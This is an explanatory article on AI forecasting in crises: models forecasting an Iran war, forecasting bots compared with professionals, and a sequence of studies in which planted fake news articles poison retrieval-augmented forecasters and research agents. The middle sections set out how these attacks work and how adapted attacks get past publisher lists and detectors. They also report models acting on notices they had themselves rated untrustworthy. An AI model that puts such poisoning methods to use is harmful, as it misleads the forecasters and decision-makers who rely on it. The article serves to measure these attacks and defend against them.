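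The mediators' report deserved less weight than GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave it, because mediators want talks to continue and will report progress in most circumstances. If Oman would report progress with probability 0.7 when no attack was coming and 0.5 when one was, the likelihood ratio is about 0.7. That lowers the five models' average forecast of a strike from 81% to only about 75%. Metaculus forecasters drew the opposite conclusion from the same round of talks because they looked at how it had ended.

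There seems to be no pair of human and AI forecasts of this war on the same question, on the same day and with the same deadline. The models' 81% is close to Sentinel's 79% and the 75% on Good Judgment Open, but the models had several more days of news, including the end of the Geneva round, and their question had no deadline. On ground troops, the models' scores imply an average of 62% on 3 March, about three times Sentinel's 21% six days later, but the models' forecasts were conditional on the conflict escalating further.

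### What the models read

The models' news came from 12 established outlets, including Reuters, the BBC, Al Jazeera, Fox News and Al-Monitor. The collection grew from 158 articles at the first moment to 1,787 at the last. Li and colleagues did not remove repeated or conflicting reports, because forecasters in a crisis have to cope with them too.

The models received no raw social-media claims. The fabricated pictures then spreading on X reached the models only if a newsroom reported on them, and no one had planted false articles in the collection. Editors had already removed the weakest claims and added sources or warnings to others. The scores therefore measure how well the models reason from edited news, and do not show whether the same models could have judged an anonymous clip of a burning tower in its first hour. Sentinel's forecasters, by contrast, had posts from X and Reddit to work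 from.

By the end, the models were also reading far fewer than the 1,787 articles collected. Li and colleagues capped the input at 480,000 characters and dropped the oldest articles first. The first 158 articles took up about 244,000 characters, so if later ones were of similar length, only about 300 would have fitted. By then the collection was growing by more than 200 articles a day. On that estimate, the input on 6 March contained little more than the previous day's news, and the models would have read a correction to a claim from the first weekend only if a recent article included it.

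Some of the news also contained information from after the forecast date. The study dates the succession of Mojtaba Khamenei to 3 March, yet Claude's answer for 28 February on whether Iran would retaliate names him as the new leader and mentions Iranian missile strikes on American bases in five countries. The most likely explanation is that news sites updated pages without changing their dates, as they often do. Claude gave retaliation a 95% probability, the highest of the five figures, but it based this partly on reports of the outcome. Ending a model's training before a war prevents it from remembering the outcome, but not from reading about it in an article updated later. The early scores are therefore probably somewhat too high.

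### Bots against professional forecasters

A fairer comparison of people and machines comes from a tournament that Metaculus ran from 7 January to 15 April 2026. It had 173 bots and 297 scored questions on subjects from elections to company results. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the other questions, combined their forecasts, and compared them with the professionals' combined forecasts.

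The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability for it. The bots averaged −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), which means they typically gave the actual outcome about 1% less probability, in relative terms, than the professionals did. The professionals' lead could be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the score was −20.03, equivalent to about 18% less probability.

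Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The professionals' team was ahead on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Combining forecasts also helped the bots up to a point. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals. Teams of up to ten bots did better, but a team of all 173 did clearly worse because weak bots made the combined forecast less accurate.

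Bots improved by almost 19 points in less than a year, and many of those in the tournament ran on models from 2025. Today's best teams of bots probably match professionals on questions of this kind, and may be ahead. It is less clear whether this holds during a war. Typical questions in the tournament were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date. Such questions are settled by what the company publishes, and few people have a reason to mislead a bot about them.

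The instructions for Metaculus's own bots also suit quiet times. They include the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world changes slowly most of the time. A bot that followed this advice closely on 23 February would have leaned towards no strike, though the advice is sound for most questions.

### How models revise, and what they do not know

Li and colleagues describe the models' accounts as shifting during the war from quick containment to a long stalemate. Sentinel's estimates for shipping changed in the same way. But the study does not measure how well models revise their forecasts, because each answer came from a new conversation in which the model had no access to its answer from the previous moment, and none of the 42 scored questions came up twice.

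Li and colleagues cite a study that did test revision, *Assessing Large Language Models in Updating Their Forecasts with New Information* (2025), which found that models' changes were typically too small and inconsistent. Excessive caution does little harm after one report but much more after several. In the earlier example of a strike with a prior probability of 5% and reports with a likelihood ratio of 8, three independent reports should raise the probability to 96%. A model that moves the log-odds only half as far each time would reach 54%. Moving half as far would also reduce the error from a single false report, which would raise the probability to 13% instead of 30%.

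Researchers cannot easily make up for the shortage of new wars by testing models on old ones. Another paper that Li and colleagues cite found that telling a model to ignore its information about a past event does not make it behave as if it lacked that information.

A model forecasting a new conflict has only the supplied articles to inform it about events, and it may doubt that they are real. In its written reasoning, Qwen described the articles as simulated future news from 2026, then reminded itself to treat them as real. Asked on 28 February whether Iran would retaliate "in response to the strikes", four of the five models wrote as if the strikes might not happen. Nearly all their articles were from before the attack, and they did not infer from the question that it had already happened.

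None of the outlets the study names is Iranian or Israeli. The models would have had only foreign reporting on what the Iranian and Israeli governments were telling their own people, which may be one reason they did worse on Iran's political choices than on gas prices. A forecaster who relies on an AI system in a new crisis can ask it to list the latest events it has information about, with dates, before asking for a probability. The forecaster could then spot a missing event or one dated in the future.

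## Planted news articles and AI forecasters

The models that forecast the Iran war read news from 12 established outlets. A forecasting system in everyday use searches a much larger archive, to which almost anyone can add. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) measured what happens when someone adds false articles to a news archive. They used a private copy of the archive and did not publish the false articles.

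### From a question to a probability

A retrieval-augmented forecaster searches for news articles, reads them and then gives a probability. Lu and Zhang followed a published design that resembles many deployed systems:

1. A language model writes five short search queries for the question.
2. A search program finds the 20 articles from the previous 60 days that are closest in meaning to the queries and the question. It does this by turning each text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers.
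3. The model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6, and the system drops those with low ratings.
4. The model summarises each remaining article in up to eight bullet points.
5. The model reads the summaries, lists reasons for and against, and gives a probability. It does this five times, and the system reports the median, which is the middle answer.

The five answers differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. Taking the median reduces that randomness but cannot remove an error in the summaries, because all five answers depend on them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about teams of AI agents: three agents that share a model or a set of documents may provide much less independent information than three separate answers suggest.

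None of the five steps checks whether an article is true. The relevance rating measures only how closely an article bears on the question.

### One planted article, then five

Lu and Zhang took 500 resolved yes/no questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects questions from forecasting sites and betting markets. Their archive held 17.4 million English-language articles from about 10,600 publishers. They dated each article by when a crawler (a program that copies web pages) collected it, because the publishers' own dates ran from 1995 to 2029. Using the collection date also guards against the kind of leak that probably helped the models in the Iran war study.

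The study tested three systems built on small open models, which anyone can download and run. Two used the same Qwen model, and the third used Hermes. The "basic" Qwen version kept up to ten articles per question. The "cautious" version kept at most five, applied a stricter relevance threshold, and was instructed to respect base rates and distrust single-source reports. For each question, a language model wrote false news articles that supported a chosen answer.

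When Lu and Zhang planted one article supporting Yes, 56% of the basic system's forecasts that had been below 50% rose above it. Ten articles moved 89% of them. Planting five articles against whichever side each forecast had favoured moved 69% of the basic system's forecasts and 73% of the cautious system's across 50%. The cautious system's Brier score worsened from 0.18 to 0.37.

Crossing 50% is a crude measure because the basic system's forecasts averaged 49% before the attack, so many started close to that threshold. The average shift from one article, 13 percentage points, is more useful to geopolitical forecasters, whose questions often start at low probabilities. A rise from 5% to 18% stays below 50% but more than triples the estimated risk.

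Some individual shifts were far larger. The basic system gave a 15% chance that China would lift its ban on Bitcoin by the end of June, while the betting market gave 1%. With five planted articles, four of which passed the filter, the system's forecast rose to 85%. The probability it gave to the cryptocurrency company Tether becoming insolvent in 2025 rose from 15% to 95%. Neither event happened. In its written reasoning, the model cited the planted articles as recent confirmed developments and discounted the base rate.

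### How good the forecasts were to begin with

The three systems were poor forecasters even without an attack.

| Forecaster | Brier score, no planted articles |
|---|---|
| Betting-market prices | 0.074 |
| A constant forecast of 15% | 0.127 |
| Basic Qwen system, without news | 0.159 |
| Cautious Qwen system | 0.184 |
| Hermes system, without news | 0.192 |
| Hermes system | 0.226 |
| Basic Qwen system | 0.250 |

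Only 15% of the questions resolved Yes, and the constant forecast benefits from knowing that base rate in hindsight. Still, every system scored worse than the constant forecast, and the basic system's Brier score of 0.250 is what a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. Reading news made both the basic system and the Hermes system less accurate, because these small models raised their probabilities after reading almost any article on the subject. The attack exploited this existing weakness, and the Brier score was already poor before it doubled.

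When the five articles all supported No, the cautious system's Brier score even improved slightly, from 0.184 to 0.177, because of the same bias. Its forecasts had been too high on average, so lowering them usually moved them closer to the truth.

### Random variation and balanced articles

Lu and Zhang ran the basic system twice on the same questions without planting anything, and 12% of its forecasts crossed 50% between runs through random variation alone. When they planted five articles per question that gave equal weight to both outcomes, 30% of the basic system's low forecasts rose above 50% and 17% of its high ones fell below it.

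Subtracting the effect of the balanced articles reduces the 69% and 73% to 46 and 50 percentage points. The 56% for one article has no exact control, since the balanced run used five. Subtracting the full 30% leaves 26 points, but this probably subtracts too much, because one balanced article should move fewer forecasts than five.

The balanced articles also raised the cautious system's Brier score from 0.184 to 0.227. Nearly a quarter of the added error from the five slanted articles may therefore have come simply from adding more text on the subject.

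### Why stricter filtering made things worse

Raising the relevance threshold removed mostly genuine news. The planted articles were about exactly the right subject, so the model gave them an average relevance of 5.8, compared with 3.4 for genuine articles. On average, planted articles filled 4.1 of the ten places available in the basic system and 3.7 of the five in the cautious system.

Articles supporting Yes shifted forecasts 18 points more than balanced articles did in the basic system, and 22 points more in the cautious one. The difference is modest, and the two systems also had different instructions, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the filter. The cautious system's instructions may even have contributed to its larger shift. They were to move far from the base rate only for concrete, confirmed developments, and a competent fabricator presents false claims as concrete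 and confirmed.

The publisher's name made almost no difference. The same articles shifted the basic system's forecasts by 21.5 points when attributed to major news agencies and by 21.2 points when attributed to obscure websites. One possible reason is that the model forecasts from bullet-point summaries, which may omit the publisher.

Even without planted articles, the system was also badly wrong on questions where real coverage pointed to the wrong answer, as reports of a letter of apology from President Zelensky to President Trump did. In a related test, *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that adding true documents that answered a slightly different question from the one asked lowered the accuracy of AI search agents by 5.9 percentage points on average. A forecaster who asks about a strike in March could get an answer based on accurate reports of a strike in February.

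### Three defences

Lu and Zhang tried three protections on the basic system. The table shows how many eligible forecasts crossed 50% when the articles supported Yes. About 12% to 13% would cross through random variation.

| Defence | Forecasts moved |
|---|---|
| None, five planted articles | 74% |
| Approved publishers only, five articles | 14% |
| Separate forecast per article, one article | 18% |
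| Separate forecast per article, five articles | 52% |
| Detection of machine-written text, five articles | The detector removed every planted article |

The list of approved publishers contained the 2,000 most common ones in the archive. Using it did not change the system's accuracy on ordinary days, but publisher names in such an archive are unverified. The list also does not guard against honest errors, such as the AP's mistaken report about Przewodów.

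In the separate-forecast defence, the model makes one forecast from each article and one without any, and the system reports the median. If one of seven forecasts relies on a false article, the median barely moves, but if four do, the median is one of those four. The method therefore protects only while false articles are a minority. It also improved the system's ordinary Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222.

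The detector measures how predictable a text is to a language model, because machine-written text tends to be more predictable than a journalist's. At the threshold used, it wrongly removed 5% of genuine articles. It would also miss a false report written by a person.

Lu and Zhang found that an attacker who adapted to a defence could get past any of the three with little effort. Adapted attacks moved 77% of forecasts protected by the approved list and 67% of those protected by the detector.

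### Do stronger models resist?

Lu and Zhang suggested that larger models might be more sceptical. Two months later, Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested five much stronger models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.20. They also used published descriptions to rebuild two leading forecasting systems, the AIA Forecaster from the investment firm Bridgewater and a system from xAI, the developer of Grok. Their test set combined questions about share prices with 308 resolved betting-market questions on sport, politics and the economy.

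When Zhang and Stadie put one false article at the top of the model's reading, it reversed 74% of the betting-market forecasts that had disagreed with it. The figure was 88% in politics and 51% in sport. Among all forecasts, a false article in that position switched 52% to the other side and a genuine article switched 17%, so the false claim had more effect than the extra reading.

When the systems did their own searching, the more thorough ones were more exposed. These are the results for political questions:

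| System | Found the false article | Opposing forecasts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| One search, one forecast | 33% | 31% |
| Rebuilt AIA Forecaster | 98% | 63% |
| Rebuilt xAI system | 97% | 74% |

The AIA Forecaster has ten agents that each make up to six searches, which helps it find obscure news and obscure fabrications alike. The exposure figures may be too high for the open web, because each test archive held only about 4,000 short passages. However, Lu and Zhang's simpler system retrieved planted articles 84% of the time from a collection of 17.4 million.

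Reversals were less frequent on questions with longer horizons. On a set of share-price questions, one article reversed 72% of opposing forecasts for the next seven days but 54% of those for the next 30 days. Crisis forecasts usually have short deadlines, so the 72% figure is probably more relevant.

Someone who checked only the system's average accuracy would not have noticed the attack. On the share-price questions, the system predicted the right direction 48% of the time before the attack and 52% after it. But its forecasts now mostly followed the attacker's guesses. When the false article pointed the right way, accuracy rose from 46% to 86%, and when it pointed the wrong way, accuracy fell from 50% to 15%.

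Conflicting reports, which are normal in a crisis, did not make the models more cautious. Zhang and Stadie planted two false articles that pointed in opposite directions. In 83% of cases the model's explanation mentioned the conflict, but none of the 614 explanations hedged on the direction of the forecast. One model forecast that a company's shares would rise by 4% in five days, but forecast a fall of 6.5% when Zhang and Stadie swapped the order of the two articles.

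### Research agents and the easy answer

Studies of AI agents that answer factual questions have found similar results, and one of them includes people for comparison. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) built small artificial internets with thousands of articles and placed one false article at the top of the first search results. *DRNOISE* (2026) set 100 tasks whose answers an agent could work out by combining ordinary business records, then added one document that directly stated a wrong answer.

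| Test | Who answered | Correct without the false document | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DRNOISE* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% |
| *DRNOISE* | GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% |
| Shah and Ozgur | GPT-5 | 65% | 18% |
| Shah and Ozgur | People | 98% | 93% |

The people used the same search tool as GPT-5, so the correct answers were available to GPT-5, though only a small group of people took part. GPT-5 searched about as much with the false article as without it and remained highly confident in its wrong answers.

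GPT-5.4 made fewer searches in *DRNOISE* once the false document was available, 4.5 on average instead of 7.1. When the researchers gave it all the records along with the false document, it answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly, so it could reason about the conflicting evidence but usually stopped searching too soon. Replacing some of the records with a report that stated the true answer outright raised its accuracy from 12% to 63%. Wartime claims often have the same imbalance. "Karachi port is destroyed" is one sentence, while the evidence against it was scattered over several sources.

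The false document's apparent source mattered more in these tests than in Lu and Zhang's. Among tasks that GPT-5.4 had solved without the false document, it adopted the wrong answer 54% of the time when the document was an anonymous forum post, 84% when it was a trade-magazine article, and 83% when it was an official audit report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that write long research reports, including Google's Gemini Deep Research. Gemini adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the documents came from a prestigious institution and in 8% when they came from an obscure one. Impersonating a respected source may therefore work better against some systems than Lu and Zhang's result suggests.

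False documents also misled agents more often when they arrived late. Across six open-source combinations of agent and model, they led to a false conclusion in about 40% of reports if they arrived before the research began, but in 86% if they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. A forecasting system that receives an alert minutes before its deadline has just as little time to look for contrary evidence.

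### Doubts that change nothing

Models often express doubt about a claim and then act on it anyway. In the AIA Forecaster, a supervisor model reviews the forecasts of ten agents. In 29% of attacked runs, the supervisor noted that the event depended on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But the system uses the supervisor's forecast only when the supervisor is highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs, so the doubt usually had no effect.

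Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, found a wider gap in a different setting. They showed five models false notices about payments, passwords and schedules, asked how credible each notice was, and then asked the model to carry out the request. The models acted on 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated untrustworthy. Some of this may be obedience, since a user had directly asked for the action. The result is still a reason to check how a forecast changes after a doubtful report, not only whether the explanation contains a caveat.

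Convincing fabricated evidence can also reduce a model's doubts about a false claim. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rate false claims from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). GPT-5 gave the subtlest claims an average of 1.9 without supporting material and 3.9 with fabricated evidence. Across all the models, ratings rose by 93% on average.

### What scepticism costs

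Warnings help models resist false information, but they also make them reject true information. In Kanaan and colleagues' test, a simple warning cut the share of harmful notices that Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on from 29% to 7%, but it also cut the model's completion of legitimate requests from 89% to 48%. In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 12% to 28%, and more specific guidance raised it to 67%. The specific guidance told the agent to distrust summaries, so it would help less against other kinds of false documents.

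Models asked to spot fabrications have the same difficulty. Zhang and Stadie showed four models one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated. The models classified 98% of the invented articles as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. If one new article in 20 is false, an article flagged as fabricated has only about a 10% chance of being false. The models cannot check events that happened after their training, so a surprising true story looks much like an invented one.

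A filter based on these judgements removed nearly all the invented articles and 47% of the genuine new ones. If losing a true story does as much harm as following a false one, the filter is worth using only when more than about a third of new articles are false. If following a false story is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 4.5%. A system that forecasts for a government in wartime might reasonably accept the loss of true stories, but one that follows company earnings probably should not.

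Zhang and Stadie also combined the filter with a version of the separate-forecast method in which each forecast drew on a different part of the archive. The combination withstood up to four planted articles, but larger attacks still succeeded. It also changed 29% of decisions on days without an attack, compared with 9% for running the system again. The combination requires control of the archive, which a system that searches the open web does not have.

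Telling models which reports share a source has a similar but smaller drawback. According to *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), this can also reduce the weight they give to reports that are not copies.

### When following a single article is reasonable

Moving a forecast after one article can be reasonable. Zhang and Stadie did not test how people would respond to their false articles. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of having happened, and an unfamiliar website reports it. If such a report is 20 times as likely when the event is real, the probability rises to 51%. If other outlets would already have covered 90% of such events, but none has covered this one, the lack of other coverage has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and lowers the probability to about 10%. If they would have covered only 30% of such events so soon, the ratio is 0.7 and the probability is still 42%.

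The models' mistake was skipping this second step when they could have taken it. Zhang and Stadie propose a rule that automatically gives less weight to events with a single source, but nobody has tested it in these systems. A forecaster can do something similar by asking the AI system which event its forecast depends on, then rerunning the forecast without any article that reports that event. If the probability falls from 85% to 15%, the forecast depends on that one claim, and the forecaster should look for independent corroboration before using the higher number.

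## What the cases share, and how to calibrate on new claims

The table compares the incidents. Where a cell has three numbers, they are the claims confirmed, refuted and undecided.

| Case | Claim | Outcome | Time to correction | Who gained from the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Przewodów, 2022 | Russian missiles hit Poland | Explosion confirmed, attribution refuted | 1 day; 10 months for the prosecutors' finding | Nobody obvious |
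| Drone sightings, 2025 | Russian drones were there | 4 / 14 / 40 | Hours to 9 months, often never | Perhaps Russia, through the disruption |
| India–Pakistan fighting, 2025 | Victories and losses | No count | 10 hours (Karachi port) to 24 days (India's lost jets) | Television channels, both governments |
| Claimed hacks, 2025 | Thefts and outages | 0 / 7 / more than 90 | Days, for the seven | The hackers |
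| Decoy bombers, 2025 | The strike force was heading for Guam | Flight confirmed, inference refuted | About a day and a half | The Pentagon |
| Three leaks, 2023–2025 | The documents meant what they seemed to mean | All three authentic, all three misleading | A day (altered slide) to never (damage to Iran) | A different party each time |
| Polish energy attack, 2025 | Which agency did it | 4 of 4 name Russia, 2 against 2 on the agency | Still open after 11 months | Perhaps the attackers |
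| Iran war pictures, 2026 | Damage and deaths | More than 110 fakes; nobody counted the genuine ones | A day or more | Accounts paid for engagement, Iranian media |
| Myrnohrad map, 2025 | Russia took a crossroads | Refuted | Hours on the map, 2 days for the apology | Bettors who held Yes |

Only a few of these entries are counts. Trouw and Dronewatch counted the drone reports, CloudSEK checked seven of the claimed hacks, and The New York Times counted fake pictures. The four attributions in the Polish case are published findings, but not proof. The other outcomes are impressions from well-known examples, many of which are well known because they were wrong. The last column is entirely judgement, and a party that gained from an error did not necessarily cause it. The correction times leave out claims that nobody corrected, so corrections look faster than they are.

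### Why there is no single error rate

The drone reports and the claimed hacks are the only cases with all three numbers. Together they have four confirmed claims and 21 refuted ones, so 84% of the resolved claims were wrong. That combined rate would be far too high for a report of drone wreckage in a Romanian field and, judging by the seven hacks, too low for a hacktivist's claim.

The location of a reported incident matters as much as the type of claim. ACLED, which records political violence, lists at least 50 violations of the airspace of countries on Ukraine's western borders since February 2022. Most were crashes of stray Russian and Ukrainian drones and missiles, and over 85% happened in Moldova and Romania. Investigators can usually settle whether something crashed because a crash leaves debris, while a light seen over Copenhagen leaves nothing to examine.

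Incident rates also change quickly. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counted nine drone incidents in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in all of 2025, and at least 15 in 2026 by 21 May. The 2026 monthly rate was about four times the 2025 rate, so a forecaster who relied on the 2025 figure would have started with far too low an estimate.

### What went wrong in each case

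Some claims described an event that never happened, such as the destruction of Karachi port. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Panic After Iranian Attack In U.S* (2026) describes a recent example, a clip shared in early December 2026 as proof of an Iranian attack on the United States. The clip had been online since at least late August. A low prior is the best protection against such claims, because a real attack would have produced an enormous amount of other evidence.

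The strike in Bahrain was real, although a video of a burning tower was fake. Exposing the video should have left the estimated probability of the strike almost unchanged.

The bombers' track over the Pacific was real, but the inference drawn from it was false. The track would have passed checks of place, time and origin. The useful question was what it would have looked like if the attack were coming from the other direction.

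In the Polish energy case, investigators agreed on which state was responsible but not on which of its agencies. The disagreement only affects forecasts that depend on the agency, such as where the same hackers will strike next.

At Myrnohrad and in the altered slide among the Discord files, somebody tampered with the record itself. This is hard to guard against because people check other claims against the record. The remedy is to compare the record with an earlier copy or a rival record, and to wait for the next full update.

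Checking the images would have exposed the clip of panic and the video of the tower, but it would not have helped with the bombers, the hackers or the map.

### Copies and independent reports

In the earlier example, one report with a likelihood ratio of 8 raised the chance of a cross-border strike from 5% to about 30%. A second, independent report with the same ratio would raise it to about 77%, while a copy of the first would leave it at about 30%.

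The forecaster usually doesn't know which kind the second report is. Let *c* be the chance that the second outlet is repeating the first, which it would do whether or not a strike had happened. The second report then appears with probability *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.8 after a real strike and *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.1 without one. If *c* is 70%, the ratio is

(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8) / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.94 / 0.73 ≈ 1.3

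and the probability rises only to about 35%.

| Chance that the second report is a copy | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 77% |
| 10% | 4.3 | 65% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 49% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 41% |
| 70% | 1.3 | 35% |
| 100% | 1 | 30% |

The first doubts about a report's independence lower its likelihood ratio the most. A 10% chance that the report was copied nearly halves the ratio, because a source that copies is certain to repeat a false claim that an independent source would be unlikely to make.

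Reports from more outlets add little evidence if they may all have the same origin. Suppose there is a 70% chance that every later report repeats the first. However many appear, the chance of seeing them all is at least 0.7 if there was no strike and at most 1 if there was. Their combined likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, and the probability of a strike cannot pass 38%. Only evidence that one of the outlets has its own source can raise the probability further.

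### How common copying is

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical texts and matched 18.9% of the articles to one from another outlet. The true share is higher, because their sample left out many of the originals and their method missed every reworded copy they tested it on. In a sample of 150 matches, which an AI assistant labelled and the researchers partly checked, most were agency stories or articles shared between outlets with the same owner.

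A forecaster instead needs to know how often two outlets that report the same event share a source. The researchers collected 250 pairs of articles that seemed to cover one event in different words, and two of them labelled the pairs separately. They agreed that 100 pairs were independent reports and that 63 came from one source. They excluded 40 pairs about different events, 22 unclear pairs and 25 on which they disagreed. Of the remaining 163 pairs, 39% shared a source. That share would be 34% if all 22 unclear pairs were independent and 46% if they all shared a source.

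With *c* at 39%, the second strike report raises the probability from 30% to about 45%. The 39% comes from ordinary news, and *c* is probably higher in the first hours of a crisis, when few reporters have their own information.

Forecasters can't tell from the text of matching reports alone how much weight to give them. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) considers a question with even odds and two matching reports, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. If one report is a copy of the other, the correct probability is 70%. If they are independent, it is about 84.5%. The text is identical in both cases, so a forecaster who relies on it alone will be off by at least seven percentage points in one of them.

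According to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), a review of methods for resolving conflicts between databases, the main clue to copying is that copiers repeat their source's mistakes. The same misspelt village name or impossible casualty figure in two reports is therefore strong evidence that they share a source. New details are weaker evidence of independence. Metales and colleagues flagged any report that added few names, dates or numbers to an earlier one. They flagged 12 of the 163 pairs, and 11 of those shared a source. But so did 52 of the 151 unflagged pairs, because journalists often add their own details to an agency story.

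Reports can also partly overlap, as when two reporters separately interview the same official. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* gives exact weights for an artificial case in which each report is right 65% of the time. If the errors of any two reports from one source have a correlation of 0.3, the second report is worth about 0.53 of an independent report and the third 0.18. At a correlation of 0.6, the second is worth 0.24 and the third 0.03. With a weight of 0.53, the strike report's ratio would be about 3 instead of 8, and the probability would be about 56%.

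### A procedure for new claims

1. Start from the record of this type of claim in this kind of place. For the likelihood ratio, use how often false reports appear when nothing has happened, not the share of reports that turned out false.
2. Ask who could have planted the evidence, and how cheaply. If a government could stage it, raise the probability of seeing it when the claim is false.
3. Count origins, not outlets, and write down the chance that two reports share one.
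4. Forecast the consequence separately. Make one estimate for a true report and another for a false report that people believe.
5. Set a time to recheck, based on when better evidence should appear, such as daylight, the next satellite image or an official briefing.
6. When a source withdraws a report, remove all of its effect, including its effect through copies.

The last step needs some care because, as *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) points out, withdrawing evidence does not assert the opposite, and belief should rest on the evidence that remains. Suppose the first outlet withdraws its strike report because its source was unreliable. If the second outlet had its own source, the probability of a strike falls from 77% to 30%. If there is a 70% chance that the second outlet was copying the first, the probability falls from 35% to about 6%. A refutation would lower the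 probability further, because it shows that no strike happened.

### One question worked through

For example, a forecaster on the night of 9 September 2025 might have asked whether Poland would request consultations under Article 4 of NATO's treaty within three days. The past incidents and the outcome are real, but the order of the reports is simplified and the other numbers are assumptions.

ACLED records only four earlier incidents in Poland since the full-scale invasion, about one every ten months, so the chance of one on an average night was about 0.3%. A night of heavy bombardment near the border might justify an estimate of 1% for an incursion by many drones. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Poland would request consultations after such an incursion and a 1% chance otherwise.

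| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Many drones in Poland | Request for consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1% | 2% |
| One local post | 8 | 7% | 8% |
| Another account says the same, 70% chance of a copy | 1.3 | 9% | 9% |
| Airports close | 2 | 17% | 16% |
| The armed forces say they have shot drones down | 50 | 91% | 82% |
| Searchers find wreckage in several places | 50 | over 99% | 90% |

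The airport closures get a low ratio because airports also close after false reports. The military statement gets a high one because Poland's armed forces can observe their own airspace and had little reason to invent an incursion.

The time to recheck is the next morning, when people can search the fields. If many drones had crossed, searchers would have perhaps a 95% chance of finding at least one by noon. If they had found nothing by then, the estimate should have fallen from 91% to about 34%. If the armed forces had withdrawn their statement during the night, the estimate should have gone back to 17%, or to 9% if the airports had closed only because of the same military information.

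At least 19 drones had crossed into Poland, according to *A Three Body Problem*, a Deep Cuts issue brief on air incursions, and Poland requested consultations. The brief adds that none of the drones turned out to be armed, so forecasting retaliation would also have required estimating whether Russia had meant to attack.

### What an AI tool needs in addition

AI models do not reliably discount copies of the same report. Metales and colleagues gave four models false claims about invented people. Phi4, a small open model, accepted 21% of the claims after seeing one report and 90% after seeing three identical reprints from different outlets. A note saying that the reprints all came from one agency story hardly changed its answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including the true ones.

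Asking a model which source is more reliable does not show whether it uses the answer when choosing. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 invented disputes. Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, yet its choices stayed the same when the researchers swapped the two records. GPT-6 Sol reversed its choice every time. But its choices shifted by less than one percentage point depending on whether reports were independent, while those of the older GPT-5.4 shifted by 70 points.

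The best models can combine related reports accurately when told how the reports are related. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were given reports grouped by source and told exactly how strongly the reports depended on each other. They came within 0.001 of the correct probability in at least 2,970 of 2,976 cases. The simpler instruction to count each source once made their estimates worse when the reports were in fact independent. They followed it in all 744 such cases, which added about 0.044 to their expected Brier scores.

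The missing step is therefore tracing reports to their origins, which a tool should do outside the model. It can record who quoted whom and who published first, then show the model one report per origin. Metales and colleagues tested this on a simulated stream of true and false news. The share of copied lies that the four models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while the share of true claims they accepted fell by no more than about four points on average. The method does not work against sources that agree on a lie without copying each other.

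A publisher's name can't replace tracing a report to its source, because anyone can type the name. Lu and Zhang conclude that checks on publishers need something harder to forge, such as signed feeds or verified domains. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that models weigh a report differently depending on its claimed origin, even when nothing authenticates that origin.

The tool should also make a separate forecast from each origin. Lu and Zhang's version, which made one forecast per article, withstood one planted article but not five. Grouping by origin would reduce five copies to one forecast. It might not have helped in their attack, however, because a model wrote the planted articles from different angles, such as a breaking report or a panel of experts, and a text comparison could easily have missed their shared origin.

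When the separate forecasts conflict, the tool should report the disagreement. If forecasts from four origins are 85%, 15%, 12% and 10%, the median of about 14% hides the spread. A more useful output would be "14%, with a range of 10% to 85%, and the high figure depends on one report", so the analyst knows which claim to check. The analyst's agreement with the tool adds little evidence if both have read the same news. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that people who treat an AI's opinion as independent of their own count the shared information twice.

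Finally, the tool should log each claim's exact wording, earliest known origin, time, probability and recheck time, and add the outcome later. The log also helps catch old fakes that return. On 3 November 2026, people shared a video as footage of a new Iranian attack on an American aircraft carrier. According to Lead Stories' *Old Video Does NOT Show Iranian Attack On U.S. Aircraft Carrier* (2026), it was an AI-made clip that had been online for months, and the site had already debunked another claim based on it.

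A log takes time to become useful. After 50 resolved claims of one type, an error rate of 30% could be 13 points too high or too low. After 200, the margin is about six points. Undecided claims should stay in the log, marked undecided, since leaving them out can change the rate as much as it did for the drones.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Start from the record | Training that covered base rates reduced overconfidence in ordinary forecasts; no trial on unverified claims |
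| Ask who could have planted it | Proposal |
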